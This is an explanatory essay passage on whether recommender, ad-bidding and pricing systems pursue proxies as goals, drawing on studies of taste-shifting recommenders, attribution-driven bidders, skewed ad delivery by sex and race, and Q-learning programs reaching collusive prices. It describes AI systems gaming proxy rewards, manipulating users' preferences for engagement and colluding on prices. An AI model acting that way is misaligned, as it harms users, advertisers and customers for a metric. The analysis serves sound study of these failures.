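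Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing an article increases users' interest in its topic, and groups of users who dislike what they see gradually leave. Any recommender in this simulation changes its audience from the start. Population-based training raised accuracy sooner and changed the audience faster than ordinary training did. When the two were compared at equal accuracy, it changed the audience more only above 60 per cent accuracy, and changed it less at low accuracy. Exploiting changes in the audience seems to have required both selection on later results and a learner good enough to benefit.

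Like population-based training, a company's A/B test favours whichever version scores best after its effects on users have had time to appear. Kuaishou's retention test ran for more than 100 days, so a version that changed people's habits would have received credit for doing so. The resemblance is loose, because a company compares a few versions over weeks, while the population in the experiments copied successful learners' parameters every few steps. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited another. This largely removed the problem in the two simple tests but did not work in the news recommender.

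### Users who become easier to please

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which each user's tastes are a direction on a circle. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Tastes drift towards what users expect to be shown. Carroll and colleagues measured the engagement each recommender achieved. They then valued the same choices by users' initial tastes, and again by the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations.

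| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts immediate engagement only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Counts later engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Counts later engagement, trained in a simulator fitted to records | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 |
| Counts later engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

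Counting later engagement raised the proxy but opened a wide gap between it and the target, if the target is what users originally liked. The recommender trained in a simulator learned from a model fitted to 7,500 recorded histories and did not encounter the simulated users themselves until its evaluation. Its choices scored even lower when judged by users' original tastes. The crucial difference between recommenders was how far ahead they counted engagement, not whether they learned live.

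The recommender that counted only immediate engagement also moved users' tastes in the same direction, though much less. A change in users' tastes is therefore fairly weak evidence that the system gained by it, since such a change would be likely either way. The size of the change, compared with what random recommendations would cause, is more informative.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a forward-looking recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, and they warn that real settings may differ. The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou measured watch time, return visits and similar behaviour, so their results don't show whether people's tastes changed or whether the recommender benefited from changing them.

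### What matters more than the label "online"

Either the software or its engineers can do the exploring. Chen and colleagues ruled out completely random trials at YouTube because these could lead to inappropriate recommendations. Their program instead drew some of its nominations at random from videos it already rated highly. They gave this version to 5 per cent of users and trained it partly on the results, which raised watch time by 0.07 per cent. Software that explores can find a strategy that no engineer proposed, but when all the variation comes from engineers trying new versions, a surprising result is more informative about how they selected those versions.

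How far ahead a system counts rewards also matters, and this varies widely among both online and offline systems. In Kuaishou's retention learner, each visit counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, so a delay 14 visits from now still has about half the weight of one today. The discount factor in the code can understate the real horizon, because a version may be chosen over others for effects that the learner itself does not count.

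Finally, systems differ in whether their actions affect the data they later learn from. In the weaker form of this effect, actions only determine which results the system sees. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) isolates this form unusually well by comparing two versions of a video recommender. The reward was based on how long a user played a video compared with others of similar length. The first version learned only from reactions to an older system's recommendations. The second, with about the same amount of data, also learned from reactions to OneRec's own. On Kuaishou's main app, the first version raised watch time by 1.05 per cent, but video views fell by 0.9 per cent and comments by 5 per cent. The second raised watch time by 0.65 per cent, views by 0.7 per cent and comments by 6.4 per cent.

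So the version that learned from another system's record pushed watch time higher at the expense of other things Kuaishou measures. If learning from its own consequences were what makes a system pursue a proxy narrowly, we would expect the opposite. Feedback on its own recommendations may have taught the other version which of them were mistakes. This is one comparison with one reward, but the same pattern appeared in watch time, views and comments on Kuaishou's second app.

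In the stronger sense, a system's actions change the people or programs it will deal with next. Viewers' tastes probably shift slowly, but a rival's pricing software may react to a price cut within minutes. A pricing program that faces such rivals can learn that its own price influences theirs, if it experiments with prices itself and its objective includes later profit. The argument from live learning is strong for a program like that, but much weaker for a bandit that sells to a steady stream of new customers, even though the bandit learns online from every sale.

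## Ad bidders that buy credit for sales that would happen anyway

A program that bids for advertising space faces a problem more like a bandit problem with a steady stream of new customers than like pricing against a rival. It pays for a chance to show someone an ad, and learns later whether the person bought something and the ad got the credit. But the shop might have made a credited sale without the ad. Advertisers can measure how often this happens by withholding an ad from randomly chosen people, and some have done so on a very large scale.

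### From a prediction to a bid

Advertisers traditionally chose a bid for each group of search terms. With auto-bidding, the advertiser sets a goal and some limits, and a program turns them into a bid for each auction (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, a survey by Google researchers). A common goal is to get as many conversions (sales, sign-ups or other actions the advertiser wants) as possible while keeping their average cost below a target. Google's version, Smart Bidding, optimizes for conversions or their value in every auction, according to Google's *About Smart Bidding*.

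A typical program goes through five steps:

1. Someone opens a page with space for an ad. The program predicts the chance that this person, if shown the ad, will make a purchase that the ad gets credit for.
2. It multiplies this chance by the advertiser's target cost, or by the value the advertiser puts on a credited sale.
3. It multiplies the result by a number that it adjusts over time to keep spending within the advertiser's limits.
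4. It submits this bid, and if the bid wins, the person sees the ad.
5. It records the price it paid and any credited sales that follow, and uses them in later bids.

*Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) writes the first three steps as a formula, bid = μ × t × p, where μ is the multiplier, t is the target cost and p is the predicted chance of a conversion.

The multiplier and the prediction learn at different speeds. Suppose a campaign has $1,000 to spend over 1,000 auctions, or $1 per auction. In one method that Aggarwal and colleagues describe, winning the first auction at a price of $3 would lower later bids by about 6 per cent, and losing the next would raise them again by about 3 per cent. Engineers usually train the prediction models offline, on records from many advertisers over long periods. The predictions may also adapt during a campaign. PPC Land quotes a Google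 product manager as saying that the system learns as new conversions come in and adjusts quickly.

### Credited sales and incremental sales

Attribution assigns credit for a sale to the ads that came before it. Last-touch attribution gives all the credit to one ad, usually the last one before the purchase (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*). Last-click attribution also requires the person to have clicked on that ad. An incremental sale is one that would not have happened without the ad. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad, so measuring incremental sales takes an experiment that compares groups.

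Suppose a shop values a sale at $20, its ad gets credit for every purchase by someone who saw it, and each showing costs 15 cents.

| | Loyal customers | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 10.5% | 2% |
| Bid at $20 per credited sale | $2.10 | $0.40 |
| Incremental value of a showing | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Credited sales per 1,000 showings | 105 | 20 |
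| Incremental sales per 1,000 showings | 5 | 10 |
| Cost per credited sale | $1.43 | $7.50 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $30 | $15 |

The program bids five times as much for loyal customers, although the ad produces twice as many extra sales among new ones. The shop loses 5 cents each time a loyal customer sees the ad and gains 5 cents each time a new customer does, but a report based on credited sales makes loyal customers look like the better buy. A tight budget makes this worse if it pushes the multiplier below 0.375, because the bid for new customers then drops under 15 cents and the whole budget goes to loyal customers.

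Attribution can also give an ad too little credit. A Meta white paper hosted by IAB UK estimates that such methods assign 31 per cent of Meta's incremental conversions to other channels. Meta has an interest in reporting a high figure, but the mechanism is plausible, since someone may discover a product on Instagram and later buy it through a search ad.

### What happened when advertisers withheld ads

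The best-known evidence comes from eBay and is more than a decade old. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports field experiments in which eBay stopped buying search ads in some places and kept buying them in others. Ads on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit. On other searches, new and infrequent users responded to the ads, but eBay spent most of the money on frequent users, who did not. Non-experimental estimates had put the returns several times too high. The study did not examine how bidding software had come to choose the ads.

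Facebook's experiments come closer to showing how selection works. Facebook randomly divides an advertiser's audience into a test group and a control group, and whenever the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, it shows that person the runner-up instead. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 of these experiments from 2019 and 2020 to test whether an ad's effect could be measured without the control group. It compared people who saw an ad with similar people who were eligible but didn't see it, using more than 5,000 facts about each user. For purchases and other final steps, the median increase was 5 per cent in the experiments, compared with 24 per cent using a recent machine-learning method and 64 per cent using an older matching method.

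The people who saw the ads were evidently already more likely to buy, for reasons that even Facebook's data did not capture. Facebook's auction contributes to this difference by favouring ads that it predicts a person will act on. But people who spend more time online also see more ads and buy more online, so some of the error would remain even if every bid were random.

TikTok buys advertising to attract new users. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the number of new users credited to these ads with the results of 18 rounds of experiments. In the eight results it gives in detail, the credited number was 179 to 334 per cent too high, so only 23 to 36 per cent of the credited users were incremental. TikTok's teams then used corrected figures to move money between channels, and the non-incremental share fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no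 comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

### Bidding on the difference an ad makes

A bidder can avoid the problem through lift-based bidding, which sets bids in proportion to the difference between a person's chance of buying with the ad and without it. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2015), in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection*, tested this at Yahoo with five advertisers. They estimated both chances with a single model trained on all users, not only those who had seen an ad, because more than 90 per cent of conversions came from people to whom Yahoo's system had not shown the advertiser's ads.

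The researchers randomly divided users into three equal groups. The first group saw no ads from the campaign, a standard bidder showed ads to the second group, and a lift-based bidder showed ads to the third. The two bidders had equal budgets for a week, and the researchers counted conversions over three weeks. Because the advertisers paid a fixed price per credited conversion, both bidders got credit for the same number of conversions.

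| Advertiser | Credited conversions (each bidder) | Extra conversions, standard bidder | Extra conversions, lift-based bidder | Added cost of ad space with lift-based bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 72 | 184 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 80 | 73 | 157 | 37.8% |
| 3 | 240 | 39 | 71 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 200 | 124 | 579 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 500 | 1,098 | 2,681 | 21.8% |

The two bidders looked equally good on credited totals, but the lift-based bidder produced 82 to 367 per cent more extra conversions. For the third advertiser, the gap is only 32 conversions out of about 1,500 in each group, which could easily be chance, but the results for the fourth and fifth are hard to dismiss as chance. Credit was also a poor measure of the size of the effect. The standard bidder's credited total was six times the number of extra conversions for the third advertiser and less than half the number for the fifth.

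The last column helps explain why the industry didn't switch. The advertiser pays the bidding firm for credited conversions, and the firm pays for the ad space. In the shop example, a firm that earns $20 per credited sale would take in $2,100 from 1,000 showings to loyal customers and $400 from 1,000 showings to new ones. The ad space would cost $150 in either case. Xu and colleagues conclude that a rational firm will bid for whatever earns credit under the attribution rule, and that advertisers who want incremental sales should pay for those instead.

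Later work at CyberAgent, a Japanese advertising company, supports the same conclusion. *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2020) reported a field comparison in which a lift-based bidder reached 71 per cent more of its audience than a standard one and paid less than a third as much per conversion. But it got 46 per cent fewer clicks, so anyone judging by clicks would have preferred the standard bidder. *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (Moriwaki, 2022) reported that the industry had still not widely adopted the method, partly because it earned bidding firms less under the usual billing rules. Moriwaki's own version, built to fit those rules, was more profitable for both advertisers and bidding firms.

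### Meta and Google since 2025

Meta now offers a similar option. According to documentation quoted by Social Media Today, the standard setting directs ads towards conversions that follow a chosen behaviour, such as a click, within a chosen time window, while the incremental setting directs them towards conversions that a model predicts the ad will cause. AdExchanger reports that Meta trained the system on thousands of past campaigns, so advertisers can use it without withholding ads from anyone. Search Engine Land's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance* reports, citing Meta's figures, that advertisers who tried it saw an average improvement of 20 per cent.

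Outside tests were less favourable at first. *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026), by Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments, reports that from July 2024 to June 2025 the incremental setting typically produced 0.80 times the incremental return per dollar of the standard one (80 per cent interval 0.58 to 1.10). Over the next twelve months the ratio was 1.26 (1.11 to 1.43). Brands that sell only directly to consumers had the highest ratio, 1.38, while those that also sell through other channels were at 1.02. The later tests included more of the direct sellers, which explains part of the improvement. Predicted incremental sales are also a proxy, and in the first year a bidder set to pursue them did no better, and perhaps worse, than one that pursued credited sales.

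Automating more decisions hasn't reliably helped either. Marketecture's *Meta Advantage+ & Incrementality* presents Haus's review of 640 tests over 18 months. Meta's ads had a strong effect overall, but its automated Advantage+ campaigns had mixed results compared with campaigns set up by hand.

Google has concentrated on measurement. In *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025), it announced changes that make experiments easier for advertisers to run. Advertisers can use these experiments to measure what their ads achieved, but Smart Bidding still optimizes for the conversions reported to it.

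### Can credited sales be good enough?

Defenders of attribution can argue that credited sales track incremental ones quite well. The best support comes from *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023), which studied 2,226 outcomes of Meta experiments from 2019 and 2020. Last-click conversions per dollar were a third too high on average, but campaigns that ranked high on them also tended to rank high on incremental conversions (rank correlation 0.89). Decisions based on last-click conversions about whether a campaign had been worthwhile differed from those based on experiments in 12 to 20 per cent of cases.

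That is reassuring for a manager choosing between campaigns. A bidder, however, chooses between people within a campaign, and a correlation across campaigns doesn't show that it chooses well. Even if every campaign favoured loyal customers over new ones, as the shop's does, the campaigns could still rank in roughly the right order. Gordon and his co-authors also warn against extending their result to search advertising, where people often arrive already meaning to buy, and the eBay results support that caution.

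Another reply is that advertisers can correct the signal, but the simplest correction would do little for the shop. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, an experiment finds 900 incremental conversions where last-touch attribution counts 1,000, so the advertiser multiplies later counts by 0.9. If the shop's ads are shown equally often to each group, 15 of its 125 credited sales are incremental, so its factor is 0.12. The program's bids fall to about 25 cents and 5 cents, and it still bids more for loyal customers.

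The correction has to differ between groups. If experiments show that 5 in 105 credited sales to loyal customers are incremental, and 10 in 20 of those to new customers, the shop can value each credited sale at 95 cents for loyal customers and $10 for new ones. The same program, learning in the same way, then bids 10 cents for loyal customers and 20 cents for new ones, which equal the incremental values. But the shop needs experiments large enough to detect an effect of half a percentage point among loyal customers, and would have to repeat them as its customers change.

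### What the bidder has learned

Such a program has learned only to predict who will buy after seeing an ad. Its prediction model, like ByteDance's Monolith, improves by fitting recorded outcomes. People wrote the formula that turns a prediction into a bid and chose the attribution rule. If an analyst fitted the model to last year's sales, the program would bid $2.10 for a loyal customer in its first auction, before it had any results of its own. Short-sighted prediction is enough to explain the waste, without assuming that the program learned to steal credit or planned to deceive anyone.

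More exploration wouldn't help. Suppose the shop replaced the formula with a bandit that was rewarded for credited sales and sometimes withheld the ad from loyal customers. For every 1,000 customers it skipped, its credit would fall from 105 sales to none, although the shop would lose only 5 sales. The bandit would therefore treat the results as further evidence that loyal customers were worth advertising to. Exploration could reveal the waste only if the reward included sales to people who didn't see the ad.

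Of the five tests, these bidders most clearly meet the proxy gap, at least when the target is the advertiser's incremental sales. For a bidding firm that earns money on each credited sale, the gap is much smaller, and the program may be doing just what the firm wants.

The program learns only partly from the consequences of its own actions. Its multiplier adjusts to its spending within a campaign, but this changes only how much it bids overall. Its preference for likely buyers comes from the prediction model, which learns largely from other advertisers' records.

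If the platform changed which sales earn credit, the bids would probably change to match once the model had retrained on the new records, because it predicts credited sales, but this is unproven. Haus's side-by-side tests of Meta's two settings come fairly close to checking it. However, they measured returns rather than bids, and Meta's engineers had built a different model for each setting, so the tests don't show a bidder adapting by itself.

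These bidders usually don't plan ahead. A bidder that holds back money for later auctions gives up a sale now for a better one later, but it does so by following a budget rule that people designed. Its prediction for each person stops at the sale that follows the ad. None of these studies tests transfer, for example by blocking a bidder's usual route to credited sales and checking whether it finds another without retraining.

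So a bidder spending its budget on loyal customers is only weak evidence of whether it pursues credit as a goal. A fixed formula given accurate predictions would be about as likely to spend this way as a program that pursued credit.

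## Prices and ads that follow protected characteristics

The shop's bidder bid more to show the ad to loyal customers because they were likely to buy. If most of those customers were men, the ad would be shown mostly to men, even though the program had no data on anyone's sex. Researchers have found differences like this by race, sex and age in both advertising and pricing. Critics often say the software has learned to discriminate, which could mean several different things.

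### Goals, means and side effects

A system's goal is an outcome that it would reach in another way if its current way were blocked. A means is something the system does because it leads to the goal, and would stop doing if it didn't. A side effect is a result of the system's behaviour that could disappear without changing that behaviour, if everything else stayed the same. For a commuter who drives to work, arriving is the goal, taking the motorway is a means, and engine noise is a side effect, because a quieter engine would not change the route.

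Suppose a pricing program charges women more than men. The difference is a goal if the program would give up profit to keep it. Sorting customers by sex is a means if the program uses their sex, whether recorded or inferred from other data, to predict who will pay more. The difference is a side effect if the program sorts customers by something else that differs between women and men, such as past purchases.

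American employment law makes a similar distinction, which Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Bias?*. Disparate treatment means treating a candidate differently on a prohibited basis, while disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice hurts one group in particular, even if no one intended it to.

### A price gap from postcodes and past purchases

Suppose a shop buys an item for €5 and can offer it at €10 or €15. All of its 2,000 customers would buy at €10. The shop knows each customer's postcode and whether they have bought premium goods before, but not whether they belong to group A or group B.

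| Postcode and purchase history | Group A | Group B | Would buy at €15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, premium | 500 | 100 | 80% |
| North, no premium | 200 | 200 | 60% |
| South, premium | 200 | 200 | 40% |
| South, no premium | 100 | 500 | 20% |

Within each row, the two groups are equally willing to pay. A sale earns €5 at the lower price and €10 at the higher one, so the higher price earns more wherever more than half of customers would accept it. The program therefore charges €15 in the north and €10 in the south. As a result, 700 people in group A and 300 in group B face the €15 price, and the average price is €13.50 for group A and €11.50 for group B.

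Now suppose a regulator bans the use of postcodes. The program is refitted using purchase history alone. In that data, 64 per cent of premium buyers would pay €15, compared with 36 per cent of the others, so the program charges premium buyers €15. As before, 700 people in group A and 300 in group B get the higher price, and the gap is still €2. The ban reduces the shop's profit from €12,200 to €11,400 but does not help group A as a whole.

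### Women cost more to reach

Lambrecht and Tucker ran a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries. They targeted adults of both sexes and set the same maximum bid per click for everyone, initially 20 cents. Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. Among people aged 35 to 44, men got 45 per cent more showings than women.

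Women clicked on the ad in 0.167 per cent of showings and men in 0.131 per cent, so the software is unlikely to have learned that women ignored it. The gap between how many men and how many women saw the ad also had no clear relation to World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country.

Facebook suggested bids about 5 cents higher on average for women than for men, and women aged 25 to 44 were particularly expensive to reach. At an unrelated online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to add something to their cart, which may be why advertisers compete for them. An ad with one maximum bid for everyone would then lose more of the auctions for women. Lambrecht and Tucker call this explanation suggestive, since they could not see other advertisers' bids.

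Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55 per cent male at very low budgets and under 45 per cent male at high ones. If the software had been pursuing a male audience, a larger budget should not have reduced men's share. The result makes sense if men are cheaper to reach and a small budget buys the cheapest impressions (individual showings of an ad).

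Lambrecht and Tucker considered buying ads for men and women separately to even out the numbers. Facebook rejected the attempt because its anti-discrimination rules barred employment ads aimed at one sex.

### Guessing who will be interested

Cost accounts for only part of the pattern. Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad on Facebook with the same budget and targeting. Facebook showed the bodybuilding ad to an audience that was over 75 per cent male and the cosmetics ad to one that was over 90 per cent female. The difference was present from the start of each run, and the picture influenced it much more than the text or headline did. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions reversed within an hour, though men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

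They also made some pictures so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads differently depending on the hidden picture, so software had evidently classified the image and predicted who would find it relevant. The results of showing a particular ad therefore can't explain its initial skew, although the results of earlier ads presumably helped train the prediction.

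Job ads also reached skewed audiences, even with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs.

None of this establishes whether Facebook's software used sex or race as a means. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that it did. According to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023), its complaint alleged that Meta, Facebook's owner, fed information related to both into its predictions. To study what happens without such information, researchers needed a tool that ignored it.

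### Audiences built without protected fields

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people and finds others who resemble them. In a 2019 settlement with housing groups, Facebook agreed to offer a version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences, that ignored age, sex, postcode, religious and political views and several other fields. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same lists, drawn from voter records.

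Given a list of women, the ordinary tool produced an audience that was 96.1 per cent female, and the restricted tool produced one that was 91.2 per cent female. Facebook did not report race, so the researchers estimated how many people from large lists of Black and white voters in North Carolina were in each audience.

| Starting list | Tool | Black voters included | White voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
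| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

Most people in these audiences were not on the voter lists, so the racial make-up of the full audiences is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 20 lists of each kind, the restricted tool was still clearly skewed, though slightly less than the ordinary one.

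The tool looked for people similar to those on a list. Given a list of women, it would find many women just by matching online behaviour that differs between the sexes. In this experiment the researchers made the list unbalanced on purpose, but an employer could easily do so by accident. When Sapiezynski and colleagues started from email addresses of Facebook employees, a job ad targeted with the restricted tool reached an audience that was 88 per cent male, compared with 54 per cent when they started from random phone numbers.

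### A system that does pursue a group outcome

According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department believed that the 2019 settlement had not addressed delivery, the stage at which software selects who in an audience sees an ad. The department reached its own settlement with Meta in June 2022. Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and built a Variance Reduction System (VRS), under court oversight that was to last until June 27, 2026.

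Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that VRS compares two shares for each group in an ad's audience. A group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the ad's intended audience received on Meta in the previous 30 days. Its delivery share is its share of this ad's impressions. The variance is half the sum, across groups, of the absolute differences between the two shares. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent but receive 40 and 60 per cent of the impressions, each group's difference is 10 percentage points, and the variance is half of 20, or 10 percentage points.

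Meta's Variance Reduction System repeatedly measures the variance while an ad runs and adjusts bids up or down to reduce it. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance by sex within 10 points for 91.7 per cent of ads, and the variance by estimated race within 10 points for 81 per cent.

Meta's engineers gave VRS the goal of reducing the difference between groups. The module that chooses the adjustments uses a numerical summary of the person about to see the ad and the latest variance measurement to predict which adjustment will help. It doesn't receive any individual's race or sex. So a program can pursue a group outcome without being given anyone's protected characteristics, as long as it gets some signal of how the groups are faring.

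Imana and colleagues tested VRS by running 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. Variance by race was above 10 points in all 18 relevant ads without VRS and below 10 in all 18 with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the VRS ads, which makes the system look somewhat better than it is. But the shift can be seen directly in the delivery of a hair-product ad, where Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of impressions without VRS and about 43 to 44 per cent with it. When the researchers declared the ad as a job or credit ad, for which Meta applies VRS voluntarily, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent.

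On average, ads with the VRS correction reached 9.8 per cent fewer people and cost 12 per cent more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it.

If the regulator wants people to learn about housing, the impressions that VRS balances are also an imperfect proxy. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement also gives small and large ads equal weight. Using political ads as a stand-in, the researchers calculate that exempting the largest 19 per cent of ads would leave out 79 per cent of impressions. The terms permit this, though there is no evidence that Meta has done it.

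### Rulings that don't depend on a goal

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that the Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. The case drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group behind the complaint told Anadolu Ajansı that the tests used real vacancies with gender-neutral pictures and wording (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026).

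The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges in a lawsuit that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public university ads towards white users. In July 2025 the D.C. Superior Court let the case proceed in its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The court took the allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so it did not decide whether Meta discriminated.

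The Dutch ruling adds to the evidence that the disparity exists, but it is weak evidence that any software pursued it, because a company can be liable for a side effect it failed to prevent.

### Random price tests and personalized prices

Two customers may see different prices because a company is testing prices by assigning them at random. With enough customers, women and men should then see the same average price. Personalized pricing instead uses information about the customer, so average prices can differ between groups, as they did in the shop.

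*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) describes an experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, which first offered new business customers random prices. The researchers used responses to those prices to estimate how willingness to pay varied with what customers had disclosed about themselves, then tested personalized prices in the field. They estimate that the best single price would have raised profit by 55 per cent over the existing price, and that personalizing would have added another 19 per cent. More than 60 per cent of customers benefited from personalization, although customers as a whole lost. The buyers were businesses, so the experiment doesn't show how personalized pricing would affect people of different races or sexes.

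The price differences reported at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, in December 2025 look like a randomized test. For *Same Cart, Different Price*, Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports (2025) had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same products at the same stores at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23 per cent above the lowest. Instacart said that it assigned prices at random and did not use personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. Random assignment and personalization could each produce such a spread. It would be evidence of personalization if particular kinds of shopper got the higher prices across many products more often than chance would explain.

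Group differences in price can also arise without any learning. In *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015), Angwin, Mattu and Larson of ProPublica reported that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package depending on the customer's postcode. Asian people were nearly twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said it set prices by region, according to costs and competition, and an ordinary regional price list would be enough to produce such a gap.

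Learning is more plausible in ride-hailing. Pandey and Caliskan (2021), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, combined records of more than 100 million Chicago trips with census data. Fares were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, more poverty and younger residents. But this compares neighbourhoods, not riders requesting the same trip at the same moment, and driver supply and the kinds of trips people take also vary by neighbourhood. The researchers could not observe the pricing software, so they could not tell what it had learned or from what.

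### When the disparity comes back

A disparity that returns after someone removes its apparent cause can look purposeful. Facebook's restricted tool did not use sex, but when it was given a list of women, nine in ten of the people it reached were still women. When the regulator banned the use of postcodes, the shop's €2 price gap returned through purchase history. The transfer test checks for this pattern, in which a system reaches the same outcome by a different route.

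In the shop, though, we know the whole calculation, and it contains nothing about groups. The gap returned because purchase history was correlated with both group membership and willingness to pay. A program that pursued the gap would also have restored it, so the gap's return barely helps us tell such a program from one that pursues only profit (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The Facebook case is an even weaker example of transfer, because engineers built a second tool with fewer inputs and gave it the same task. The software didn't find a way around an obstacle itself.

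A more informative experiment would break the link between the groups and the useful features without changing what those features predict about willingness to pay. Suppose each row of the shop's table contained equal numbers of customers from groups A and B, and willingness to pay in each row stayed the same. A program that pursued profit would leave each row's price unchanged, and the price gap between the groups would disappear. If the program pursued the gap itself, it would search for another feature that still separated the groups, even if using it reduced profit.

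Researchers could also leave the groups where they are and make premium buyers less willing to pay €15 than other customers. After relearning, a program that pursues profit would stop charging premium buyers more, while one that pursues the price gap itself would continue.

Neither experiment rules out that a program infers a customer's group membership and uses it to predict payment. To check, researchers would have to find an estimate of group membership inside the program, alter it while keeping the customer's other details the same, and see whether the price changed.

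Nobody appears to have run these experiments on a live platform. The closest is Ali and colleagues' budget test, in which the share of men in the audience changed with the budget. VRS is the only one of these systems known to respond to the group shares themselves, and its engineers designed it to do so.

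## How independent learners arrive at high prices

When two shops sell similar goods, each shop's profit depends partly on the other's price. Two pricing programs that each learn only from their own profits can both end up charging well above the competitive price without being told to. Calvano and colleagues produced the best-known example in a simulated market. Later work has found several different mechanisms that lead to high prices, and most of them don't require a program to look beyond the current period.

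### The simulated market

Two firms each sell one product, which costs them 1 per unit. In every period, both programs pick a price at the same time from a list of fifteen, spaced evenly from 1.43 to 1.97. A logit formula then gives each firm's share of the customers:

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here q₁ is the first firm's share, and p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. Each product has quality a = 2, and a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different the products are. With a smaller μ, a price cut draws more customers from the rival.

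If both firms charge the competitive price of 1.473, the exponent (a − p)/μ is 2.108, and e^2.108 is about 8.23. Each firm gets 8.23 ÷ (8.23 + 8.23 + 1), or 47.1 per cent of customers, and earns 0.473 on each, for a profit of 0.223. If both charge the monopoly price of 1.925, each gets 36.5 per cent of customers but earns 0.925 on each, so its profit rises to about 0.338. The share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 per cent.

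A firm has an incentive to undercut here too. If its rival charges 1.925, the firm earns the most by charging about 1.66, which raises its own profit to 0.412 and cuts the rival's to 0.201.

Both firms use Q-learning with a memory of one period and a discount factor δ of 0.95. The programs start by choosing prices at random and do so less often as time passes. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, a program still chooses at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods and 14 per cent of the time after 500,000.

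### How high the prices went

The profit gain measures how far the firms get from competition towards monopoly:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A price-based collusion index makes the same comparison with prices. If both firms charge 1.775, the index is (1.775 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.67. The profit gain at that price is 0.87, because profit changes little with price near the monopoly level. A profit gain of 85 per cent therefore makes the price seem closer to the monopoly level than it is.

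Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 runs of each. Once the programs had settled, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across these combinations. The researchers then kept one combination and varied the market:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
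| Two firms, identical products | more than 77% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
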